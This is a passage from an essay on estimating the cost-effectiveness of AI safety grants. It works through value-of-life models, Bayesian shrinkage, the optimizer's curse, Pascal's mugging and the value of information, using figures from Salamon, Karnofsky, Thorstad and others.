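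The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own value of life, $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but it lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The model seems to mix its units of time, since it measures the benefit in years of consumption but counts ten years of sacrifice as one. If the cost is multiplied by ten to correct this, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the baseline share falls from 15.8% to zero. The same correction lowers the simpler formula's 1.8% to about 0.2% a year.

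The $100,000 argument still holds because it doesn't depend on the model. It implies that spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $8,500 a person, is worth doing if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Nobody knows whether spending that much would lower the risk by that amount.

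A small project can still be an excellent buy. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $1 million lowers the risk by about 1 in 9 billion. The grant at the start of this section is about 900 times as effective, but a donor can believe in it without believing that a country could spend trillions equally well.

### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley (2024) make a similar case to governments in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, without a model of the whole economy. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They think it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points or more. The calculation then takes four steps:

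1. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

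About 79% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the test counts only them. Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on future generations, which could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. They doubt that voters would accept such sacrifices. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis for road safety and pollution, and would only have to extend it to larger disasters.

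Most of the inputs are cautious, but the 0.1-point figure is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true figure were one in two thousand, the benefit would fall to $323 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test.

People may also not be willing to pay $10 million a life to avoid extinction. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) inferred a value from US spending on deflecting asteroids. By her rough estimate, $3 billion lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,000 lives in expectation. That implies a value of only about $0.75 million a life. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths,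 or they may be bad at thinking about tiny risks. Countries also have a reason to wait for others to pay, because they benefit even if another country prevents extinction.

### Cheaper ways to save a life

A more serious criticism for a donor is that $10 million per life is a very lenient threshold. A project that saves Americans at $9 million each passes a US cost-benefit test, although the same amount would save 1,800 lives through bed nets. The American figure is high because Americans can afford to pay more for safety, so it doesn't show that their lives matter more. European estimates are about half as large, according to Chevalier, which is roughly in line with lower European incomes.

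If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package lowers the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. That works out to $80,000 a life, 16 times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. In a later note, they called a reduction of 0.5 points more reasonable, which would lower the cost to $16,000 a life, about three times the cost with bed nets.

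If the American government didn't spend the $400 billion on this package, it would be more likely to spend it on something else at home than on bed nets, so the price it already pays to save American lives is a fair standard. Bed nets couldn't absorb $400 billion at $5,000 a life anyway, because malaria kills only about 600,000 people a year. But a private donor with $1 million can give to either cause, so they should compare the AI grant with a donation to the best charity that could use the money.

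### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might live later from being born. Jones made a modest allowance for them by adding one future generation as large as today's population and counting each new life as worth twice the remaining life of an American of about 40. This tripled the value at stake and raised the best share in his model from 15.8% to 29.5%. Hazem's career calculation assumed that 90 billion people were at stake.

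How many people to add depends on how long humanity would last if it survived AI. Thorstad explains this in *High risk, low reward* with a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If we survive this century, we get this one for certain, the next with probability 1 − r, the one after that with probability (1 − r)², and so on:

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r centuries.

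Preventing extinction now lets humanity survive five more centuries on average if the risk of extinction is 20% a century, and a thousand more if the risk is 0.1%. If 10 billion people live in each century, the $1 million grant saves an average of 5,000 lives in the first case and a million in the second.

If risk stays high after this century, a safety project has much less future to save, which offsets the urgency that a high risk this century seems to give it. In Thorstad's model, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%, because the first removes ten times as much risk but protects a future a tenth as long. The problem remains if value rises steadily from one century to the next, because the multiplier then becomes 1/r², which is larger but even more sensitive to later risk.

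Thorstad thinks that published estimates often overlook this. One by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level. In their most favourable model, the spending saved a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Adding a 20% risk of extinction each century from all causes raises the cost to $50–200. If the money also lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $250–1,000, which is worse than the $100 benchmark for global health.

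The usual reply is what Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis, that risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, preventing extinction now again saves a thousand centuries. But the figure falls to about 410 if the dangerous period lasts five centuries, and to about 19 if it lasts twenty. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a fall in risk. *Space settlement and the time of perils* responds that settling other worlds could lower the risk, and that Thorstad's argument leaves out the effects of AI. That omission is serious for an AI project, since whatever makes advanced AI safe might also protect humanity from later dangers.

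A stronger reply is that nobody knows *r*, and the lower possible values have more influence on the expected number of centuries saved. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 20% a century forever and a 10% chance that it is 0.1%. The expected number of centuries saved is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 104.5, about twenty times the 5 centuries expected if the risk is 20%. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this point with two economists' estimates, Nicholas Stern's 0.1% a year and Yew-Kwang Ng's, which is at least ten times lower. Someone who finds the two equally credible should end up much closer to Ng's.

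This reply is effective against anyone who is confident that the future is short. It also means a small probability of a very long future supplies nearly all the value. In the example, the 10% chance accounts for 96% of the total. Lowering that chance to 1% cuts the answer from 104.5 centuries to 15, and no one has evidence that could distinguish those two probabilities. Some people also reject the whole exercise on moral grounds, because they think failing to create a happy person harms nobody.

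### Presenting the result

A donor or analyst can avoid most of these disputes by reporting the change in risk first, with its cost, its deadline and the outcome it refers to: "For $1 million, this project lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 2060 by 1 in 10 million." The valuations can follow on separate lines, each with the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the money:

| Who counts, and the alternative use of $1 million | Value of the grant | Smallest reduction worth $1 million |
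|---|---|---|
| Americans alive today, at $10 million a life | $340 million | 1 in 3.4 billion |
| Everyone alive today, against bed nets | 800 lives against 200 | 1 in 40 million |
| Five centuries of people, against bed nets | 5,000 lives against 200 | 1 in 250 million |
| A thousand centuries of people, against bed nets | 1 million lives against 200 | 1 in 50 billion |

A reader who doesn't count future people can ignore the bottom two rows. One who thinks the grant is a hundred times less effective can compare 1 in a billion with the last column, and would find the grant worth funding in the first and last rows but not in the middle two. The table also shows which disagreements are worth pursuing. Two donors who estimate the reduction at 1 in 10 million and 1 in 20 million don't need to settle their difference, because both would fund the grant on any row.

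The rows about future people slightly favour the AI grant because they leave out the lasting benefits of bed nets. A child who survives malaria may later have children, and better health helps a country's economy grow. Anyone who relies on those rows should mention this omission or estimate the long-term effects of both the AI grant and bed nets.

Some comparisons don't require a value of life. If two projects would lower the chance of the same catastrophe, the donor can rank them by the reduction in risk per dollar. Barrett's method for valuing further research, covered in a later section, avoids putting a price on lives in a similar way.

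## How far to trust the resulting figure

Salamon told her 2009 audience not to trust her calculation too much, but added that she had discussed the estimate with a lot of people and that "the bargain seems robust". She said that if AI improved gradually, the result might be ten times lower, but that would still be an unprecedented amount of good for a little money or time.

Her figure of 800 lives per $100 soon circulated without the warning. In the discussion of the Singularity Institute's 2011 appeal, one reader promised his money if the claim of eight lives per dollar was true, and another thought any rough calculation with that result was probably wrong. In 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel attributed to Salamon the statement that each dollar donated to MIRI saves eight lives. She had spoken only of "$100 of funding", without naming a recipient, and her numbers fit a whole field's spending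 better than one small charity's.

In the argument that followed on LessWrong, one reader complained that Kruel had left out the warning, and another answered that the same claim was on the slide behind Salamon, so it wasn't a casual aside. The harshest critic called the calculation "a travesty of a Fermi estimate" (a rough calculation from a few plausible inputs) and accused her of inventing numbers and multiplying them to get a self-serving result. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, thought the warning was important context but didn't believe the estimate was nearly as robust as she had claimed. Salamon agreed with him and would no longer call a particular calculation robust. The issue now seemed more complicated to her, and her estimate of what a donation achieves was lower, though still high.

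Salamon's inputs were guesses, as the critic said, but so are everyone else's. Her bigger mistake was to claim that the result was robust. Her reason was that eight lives per dollar is 40,000 times better than saving a life for $5,000 with bed nets, so an error of a factor of ten hardly matters. A cautious donor could divide her figure by a thousand and still get $125 a life, 40 times better than bed nets. Warning donors not to trust the figure too much therefore changes nobody's decision unless they also have a way to work out how large the discount should be.

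### Combining an estimate with a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed one in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He began with restaurants. One has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, even though the first is higher. The website BeerAdvocate deals with this by adding ten imaginary average reviews to every beer. If a beer has *v* reviews averaging *R*, and the average for all beers is 3.66, then

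score = (v × R + 10 × 3.66) ÷ (v + 10).

By this formula the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

The 3.66 acts as a *prior*, the belief someone holds before seeing evidence about a particular case. Shrinkage means moving an estimate towards the prior, and moving it further the noisier the estimate is. Karnofsky used the likely size of an estimate's error in place of the number of reviews, which estimates of a charity's value don't have. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

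Suppose a project's real value is θ. Before seeing any estimate, the donor's beliefs about θ follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation τ. The estimate *x* equals θ plus an error, and the errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible θ by the probability of getting the estimate *x* if that θ were correct. The result is proportional to

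exp(−(θ − m)²/2τ² − (x − θ)²/2σ²).

The exponent is quadratic in θ, so the donor's new beliefs, the *posterior*, also follow a bell curve. Its centre is where the exponent is highest. Setting the slope to zero gives (θ − m)/τ² = (x − θ)/σ², and solving for θ gives

posterior mean = (m/τ² + x/σ²) ÷ (1/τ² + 1/σ²).

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The posterior variance is 1 ÷ (1/τ² + 1/σ²).

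### A project 10,000 times better than the benchmark

The values of projects can differ by many orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. On this scale, a benchmark project scores 0, a project ten times as good scores 1, and one 10,000 times as good scores 4. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the donor expects about two thirds of projects to be between a tenth and ten times as good as the benchmark. Someone then estimates that a project scores 4, with a standard deviation of 2, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

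The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of ¼, so the posterior mean on this scale is (0 + 4 × ¼) ÷ 1¼ = 0.8, and the variance is also 0.8. The mean converts back to 10^0.8, or about six times the benchmark. Although the estimate was 10,000 times the benchmark, the donor should think the project's true value is equally likely to be above or below about six times.

Six is the median, and the mean of a lognormal distribution is always higher than its median. The mean is 10^(μ + 1.15v), where μ and *v* are the mean and variance of the base-10 logarithm and 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10. That gives about 53 times the benchmark. The same formula gives a mean of 14 under the prior alone, so the extraordinary claim has raised the project's expected value less than fourfold.

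Suppose the donor could instead fund a project that is reliably 20 times as good as the benchmark. The speculative project has a median below 20 but a mean of 53, so its expected value is higher. However, half of that mean comes from a 2% chance that the project is more than about 440 times as good as the benchmark. If the donor believes that no project can be more than 100 times as good, the mean falls to about 14 and the reliable project has the higher expected value.

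The spread of the prior matters even more. The table keeps the same estimate and changes only how much the donor thinks projects vary:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Mean before the estimate | Median after it | Mean after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 14 | 6 | 53 |
| 1.5 | 390 | 28 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 100 | 20,000 |

With the widest prior, hearing that a project is 10,000 times as good as the benchmark *lowers* its expected value, because the donor was expecting even more on average. Few people expect that much, which is a reason to reject a prior that wide. Using no prior at all doesn't help either, because the mean in this example would then be about 400 million times the benchmark, far above the estimate itself. This is a problem for some people who told Karnofsky that their prior was so weak that they could take rough estimates more or less literally.

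Better evidence raises the median more than a bigger claim does. If the estimate were a million times the benchmark instead of 10,000, with the same error, the median would rise from 6 to 16. If the estimate stayed at 10,000 but the likely error fell from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10, the median would rise to 100. A second estimate of 10,000 by someone else would raise the median to about 22 if the errors in the two estimates were independent. Karnofsky liked that better evidence matters more, because it gives charities a reason to be open about their work. If donors took all estimates literally, a charity would do best to announce a huge number and disclose nothing that might lower it.

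With bed nets as the benchmark, the same method gives the 2009 figure of eight lives per dollar a score of 4.6. That score shrinks to 0.92, which is about eight times as good as bed nets, or $600 a life. But bed nets are among the best things a donor can fund, so they may be too generous a benchmark. If the donor expects a typical project to be a tenth as good as bed nets, the estimate falls to about 1.3 times as good as bed nets.

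### Whose prior?

The main weakness of this method is that a prior can be as arbitrary as the estimate it corrects. BeerAdvocate gives no justification for adding ten average reviews instead of one or a hundred. Karnofsky believed it had once added more, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it switched to ten. He also admitted that nobody knows the right comparison group for a charity. A deworming charity might belong with other deworming charities, health charities, or everything people do to help others. An AI safety project is even harder to place, because it could belong with charities, research projects, or attempts to prevent disasters.

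David Barry, a commenter on GiveWell's essay, tried to work out a prior from published figures. He took an estimate that charities treating a parasitic disease could save a life for about $100, and assumed that this was in the top 5% of such charities. If 95% of the charities fall within four orders of magnitude, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. The same arithmetic gives about $670 if they fall within two, and neither assumption is obviously wrong.

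Two participants in the LessWrong argument over Salamon's figure disagreed in the same way. One thought any sensible prior would give eight lives per dollar a low probability, so believing it would take a lot of evidence. The other said his prior did not do this, because he could imagine many worlds in which a small effort has a disproportionate effect.

Estimates of the cost of saving a life have risen over time. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer said that $200 could save a life, and GiveWell expected a health charity called VillageReach to save lives for under $1,000 each. By 2021 GiveWell's figure for bed nets was $5,000. Part of the rise may reflect different programmes, but Karnofsky wrote that the more GiveWell investigates an estimate of this kind, the more unwarranted optimism it finds. A donor can reasonably expect estimates for AI safety projects, which nobody can check against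 results, to be too optimistic as well.

Karnofsky's solution was to rely on intuition. He thought his brain took in more information than he could put into a formula, and he preferred to state a gut feeling openly and let others criticise it. He also objected to ad hoc discounts, such as multiplying an estimate by 10% to be safe, because their size doesn't depend on how weak the estimate is. In the example above, even a 1% multiplier would leave the project at 100 times the benchmark, when the median should be 6. But an intuition is harder to check than a formula and, as Karnofsky conceded, can be an excuse for believing what one wants.

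The philosopher Toby Ord agreed with much of the essay. If someone scores 150 on an IQ test, he said, we should expect a lower score on the next one. But he objected that Karnofsky had conflated two questions: whether to choose the option with the highest expected value, and how to calculate that value. Shrinkage is relevant only to the second. A donor who has shrunk an estimate properly can maximise expected value as usual, without subtracting anything more for weak evidence. However, Karnofsky has also argued for such a further penalty. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* maintains that a 50% chance based on shaky reasoning deserves more hesitation than a well-supported 50%, even after all the adjustments.

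### Using a prior to ignore a warning

A more worrying objection is that people can use shrinkage to dismiss real dangers. By January 1986 NASA had flown 24 space shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that *Challenger* might not survive the next launch. Someone who gave enough weight to the 24 successes could have discounted their warning almost entirely. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

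*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the decision about AI with the decision to launch *Challenger*. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise, disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement. If a choice can't be avoided, doing nothing is one of the options, and its risks have to be estimated from the same imprecise judgements.

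A prior based on humanity's survival so far is also weaker than it looks. Nobody could have observed an earlier extinction, so we would have an unbroken record of survival whether we had been safe or just lucky.

The objection shows that the danger from AI and the project's chance of working need different priors, though it doesn't undermine shrinkage itself. Charities' disappointing results are evidence about whether a project will work, but very weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. A donor who discounts the whole product because most charities overstate their results will also discount the danger. It is safer to base the prior for the danger on forecasts of the risk, and the prior for the project's success on the record of similar projects.

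### The optimizer's curse

Even if each estimate is right on average, the one that looks best is probably too high. Suppose three projects would each save 10 lives, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5 or 15. The highest estimate is 15 unless all three are 5, which happens one time in eight. The winning estimate therefore averages ⅞ × 15 + ⅛ × 5 = 13.75, and the donor will save, on average, almost four fewer lives than expected.

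Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They considered three options that are all truly worth 0, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1, and found that the best estimate averages 0.85. With thirty such options it would average about 2. The problem is smaller when the options really differ, because the best-looking one is then more likely to be the best:

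| Gap between the true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper. The original gave the overestimate in the second row as 0.22 because of an error in their simulation.

The donor may still have made the right choice. In *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is expecting too much from the chosen option, not choosing badly. One of his readers compared it to bidding for a contract, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the costs and is likely to lose money. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinkage moves them towards the same point in the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change.

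However, the curse can lead to a bad choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a donor compares ten well-understood projects, each truly worth 5, with ten speculative ones, each truly worth 4. The estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for the first group and 2 for the second. The highest estimate averages about 6.5 among the well-understood projects and 7.1 among the speculative ones, so a donor who picks the project with the highest estimate will choose a worse one more often than not.

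The remedy is to shrink the estimates toward the mean before ranking the projects. Suppose the real effects of projects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives. An estimate of 250 lives with a standard error of 50 shrinks to 200. An estimate of 400 lives with a standard error of 200 shrinks to 80. The first project is therefore the better choice, even though its original estimate was much lower.

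*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* goes further and claims that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, a donor does best by always avoiding speculative projects, no matter how good they look. That isn't true in general. In the earlier example, if the donor used the mean and didn't rule out very large effects, the project estimated at 10,000 times the benchmark still beat a reliable one worth 20 times.

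Ranking also requires the donor to know how noisy each estimate is. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that this kind of Bayesian correction is often unrealistic when people hardly understand their own uncertainty. That is a fair description of AI safety, but donors can take the simpler precaution of asking how many projects someone considered before presenting this one, and expect more disappointment if the answer is thirty than if it is three. Likewise, a donor who compares many causes and chooses AI because one calculation gave eight lives per dollar has probably picked a calculation with large errors in its favour.

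### When the argument itself is wrong

The ranges in a simulation cover errors in the inputs, but the whole argument may also be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means "the argument is sound", the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

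Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and that if the report is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The total risk is then about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

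Ord and his co-authors estimate from retraction rates that at least one scientific paper in a thousand contains a serious flaw. They divide P(A), the chance that an argument is sound, into the chance that the background theory is adequate, the chance that the model built on it is adequate, and the chance that the calculations are correct. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory well, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. One check of the calculations in *Nature* and *British Medical Journal* papers found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results.

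Calculations about AI have much less theory behind them, and readers have already found errors in them. Hazem's career calculation, for example, used a risk figure 33 times too low. Suppose a donor thinks Salamon's theory has a 70% chance of being adequate, her four-link model has a 70% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the arithmetic has a 95% chance of being correct. Her argument then has a 47% chance of being sound. If current work has only a 1% chance of saving everyone when the argument is unsound, the overall chance is 0.47 × 7.7% + 0.53 × 1%, or 4.1%.

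That is a modest change. As Ord and colleagues say, the chance of a flawed argument matters most when the calculated probability is very small, so it should worry people who are confident that AI is safe more than people who think it is fairly dangerous. Thorstad's staged estimate put the risk at 0.00002%. If his argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe in that case is 5%, the overall risk is at least 0.05%, which is 2,500 times his figure.

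A donor can't use the same reasoning alone to defend a tiny estimate of a project's effect, because the project could turn out to be far more harmful than the model implies as well as far more effective. Ord and his co-authors discuss a similar problem with dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems equally likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. An unknown flaw in the model should raise a project's expected value only if the donor has some reason to think the hidden effects are more likely to help than to harm.

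Independent arguments are the best protection against an error in any one of them. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, first argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. In case that was wrong, it argued that stable black holes could not lose their electric charge. In case that was also wrong, it argued that such black holes, if dangerous, would already have destroyed stars. For an AI project, a second person could start from a different model, such as one based on the effect of doubling the field's effort instead of Salamon's four links. Ord and his co-authors also recommend having one team make the estimate and another look for flaws in it, and testing the model's predictions about smaller, more common events.

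### Is it a Pascal's mugging?

In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile in expectation. Critics say that people who fund AI safety projects accept the same kind of deal, giving up a little money now for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

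Karnofsky thought shrinkage solved the problem. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stranger claims a value of X with an error of about X, the shrinkage formula gives an expected value of X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 then has an expected value of about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the donor should care less as the stranger promises more.

This depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Ord replied that neither a normal nor a lognormal prior is correct in the mugger's case. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 treats a value of 40 as practically impossible before any evidence. With a lognormal prior, if the error stays at a factor of 100 however large the claim is, each tenfold increase in the claim raises the expected value by 58%, so the mugger can still win by naming a large enough number.

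Whether an AI project is like the mugging is a separate question. Cory Doctorow raised a version of it in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026), after a public discussion with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had argued that it was irresponsible not to take precautions when superhuman AI might do terrible things. Doctorow compared this to Blaise Pascal's argument that it is worth believing in God in case there is a heaven, and asked, "how do you know when you've lost?" He wrote that people have already spent over $1.4 trillion and can always say that success needs more.

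This is a good question to ask a donor, who can answer it by setting a deadline. If the chain refers to AI arriving by 2060, the donor will know by then whether it did. But the $1.4 trillion was spent on building AI, not making it safe, so it isn't the cost of Bengio's precautions. Doctorow also doesn't believe that present methods will lead to intelligence at all. His main disagreement is about the first link in the chain, and he would still disagree if everyone agreed on how to treat small probabilities.

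The usual reply to the accusation is that the risk from AI isn't tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety often put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, 20% or 50%, and that even the post's own guess of 1% is an ordinary probability, about the same as the share of people with red hair. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes the same reply.

*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) shows why that isn't enough. Suppose everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send all of humanity to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you are still being mugged, because the chance that handing over your wallet makes any difference is tiny. A reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*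 similarly worried that a typical person's influence on the risk may be vanishingly small even if the risk isn't.

Thornley believes that a person's chance of making a difference in AI is high enough, because most of his readers are within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. His argument gives no number, but a chain estimate using Hazem's inputs, with the risk corrected to 25%, gives a student about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of averting a catastrophe over a whole career. "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks, so pursuing a career for odds like these is roughly in line with ordinary caution.

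A $1 million grant that lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million is outside it. But a $10 million grant with the same effect per dollar would be inside, and it would be odd if ten donors were each foolish to give $1 million while one donor was wise to give $10 million. A commenter on Thornley's post made this point with a large number of muggings, each with a tiny chance of success, that together would certainly save everyone. Refusing each one separately would send everyone to hell. So the important question is whether the whole effort could noticeably change the risk. One participant in the early LessWrong debates thought it couldn't, because he believed even unlimited funding would lower the total risk by only about 1%. He wasn't sure what that implied for his own donations.

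Another of Thornley's commenters observed that people usually cite the high risk to explain what governments, rather than individuals, should do. Thornley agreed that the argument works much better for governments, because the United States could plausibly prevent a catastrophe if it tried. He also accepted that anyone entering the field should count the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as the chance of averting one.

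A donor can test for Pascal's mugging by checking whether the decision depends on astronomical stakes. The case for the $1 million grant doesn't, because the grant beats bed nets even if only people alive today count. If it lowered the risk by only 1 in a billion, only a long future could make it the better choice. A donor who funded it on those grounds would be relying on two numbers nobody can check, one tiny and one huge, and would have much more reason to worry.

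### What an honest report states

Someone who publishes a chain estimate can make most of these problems visible in a page or less. Besides the outcome, the deadline and the cost, a reader needs to know:

- the result before and after any adjustment, and what prior the author used;
- whether the headline figure is a mean or a median, and a range around it;
- how much of the mean comes from unlikely, very large effects;
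- which inputs rest on evidence and which are guesses;
- how many other projects or causes the author compared, and whether the author would benefit from a high figure;
- how likely the author thinks it is that the whole model is wrong, and what they would believe in that case;
- the chance that the project does harm, and whether the figure already includes it;
- who has checked the calculation, and what they changed.

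For a grant, the summary might read: "Our model implies that $1 million lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 2060 by 1 in 1 million. Estimates like this are usually too high, so we use a mean of 1 in 10 million. Half of that mean comes from a 2% chance that the project is exceptionally successful. We chose the project from 30 proposals. The mean also allows for a 10% chance that the project does harm, but that 10% is a guess." A sceptical reader could replace any of these numbers, and a donor could see that the estimate has already been cut tenfold for overestimation and doesn't need to be cut for it again.

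The warning should be in the same sentence as the number, because people quote single sentences. Salamon gave her audience the figure of eight lives per dollar and her caution separately, and people repeated only the figure. "Eight lives per dollar if my guesses are right, and probably far fewer" would have been harder to misquote.

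## What it is worth to learn more before deciding

A donor who is still unsure of an estimate after adjusting it can fund the project, spend the money elsewhere, or find out more before choosing. Finding out more takes money and time, so the donor needs some idea of what the information would be worth.

Suppose a donor can fund an AI safety project that is worth 100 if safeguards are *tractable*, meaning that a good effort could get them working in time, and nothing if they aren't. The donor thinks there is a 20% chance that they are tractable. The best alternative use of the money is worth 15 for certain. (The unit could be expected lives saved, or anything else that applies to both options.) With no further information, the project is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, so the donor should fund it.

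Now suppose someone can tell the donor beforehand whether safeguards are tractable. There is a 20% chance that the answer is yes, and the donor funds the project and gets 100. There is an 80% chance that the answer is no, and the donor takes the 15 instead. The expected result is

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 15 = 32.

The answer is therefore worth 32 − 20 = 12. This gain comes entirely from the 80% chance that the donor changes the decision and gets 15 instead of nothing (0.8 × 15 = 12).

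This difference is the *expected value of perfect information*. If V is the value of an option, which depends on some unknown fact, and E is the average over the possible facts, then

value of perfect information = E[the highest V] − the highest E[V].

In the first term, the donor learns the fact and then picks the best option. In the second, the donor has to pick the option that is best on average, without learning the fact. The difference between the two is the value of knowing the answer for certain, so no study of tractability can be worth more than that. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the theory in their 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*.

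### A study that can be wrong

Suppose a study of tractability gives the right answer 80% of the time, whatever the truth is. It will come out positive in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, and half of those will be false alarms. A positive result therefore raises the chance of tractability from 20% to 50%, and the project's value to 50. A negative result lowers the chance to 0.04 ÷ 0.68, or about 6%, so the project is worth only 5.9 and the donor takes the 15. The expected result is

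0.32 × 50 + 0.68 × 15 = 26.2,

and the study is worth 6.2. That is only about half the value of perfect information, even though the study is right four times in five.

For a study that is right with probability *q*, the same steps give a value of 29*q* − 17. This is 9.1 if the study is right 90% of the time, 3.3 if it is right 70% of the time, and zero at about 59%. A study that is right 55% of the time still provides some evidence, but a negative result would lower the chance of tractability only from 20% to 17%. The project would then be worth 17, which is still more than the alternative. The study is therefore worth nothing, because the donor would fund the project whatever it found.

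Missing a tractable problem is the worse mistake, because the donor gets 15 instead of 100, a loss of 85. If the study wrongly calls a problem tractable, the donor loses only the 15 that the alternative would have brought. So a study that recognises 90% of tractable problems and 70% of intractable ones is worth 6.7, slightly more than one that is right 80% of the time in both cases. Before commissioning any study, a donor can write down what they would do after each possible result. If they would make the same grant every time, they can save the money.

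### Learning about one link

The donor may be able to study only one link of the chain. Suppose the project's value of 20 already includes an 0.8 chance that AI arrives, so the project would be worth 25 if arrival were certain. A research group offers to refine the arrival estimate, and the donor is sure the new figure will be between 0.7 and 0.9. The project will then be worth between 17.5 and 22.5, which is still more than the alternative's 15. The refined estimate is therefore worth nothing to the donor, because it would have to fall below 0.6 to change the decision.

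Suppose the donor could learn whether AI will arrive before choosing. If it will (80%), the project is worth 25, and if it won't, the donor takes the 15. The average is 23, so knowing is worth 3 more than the 20 the donor can expect otherwise. No study can settle the question today, though. Research on an event that will happen once or never usually yields only a better probability, which is worth less than knowing the outcome.

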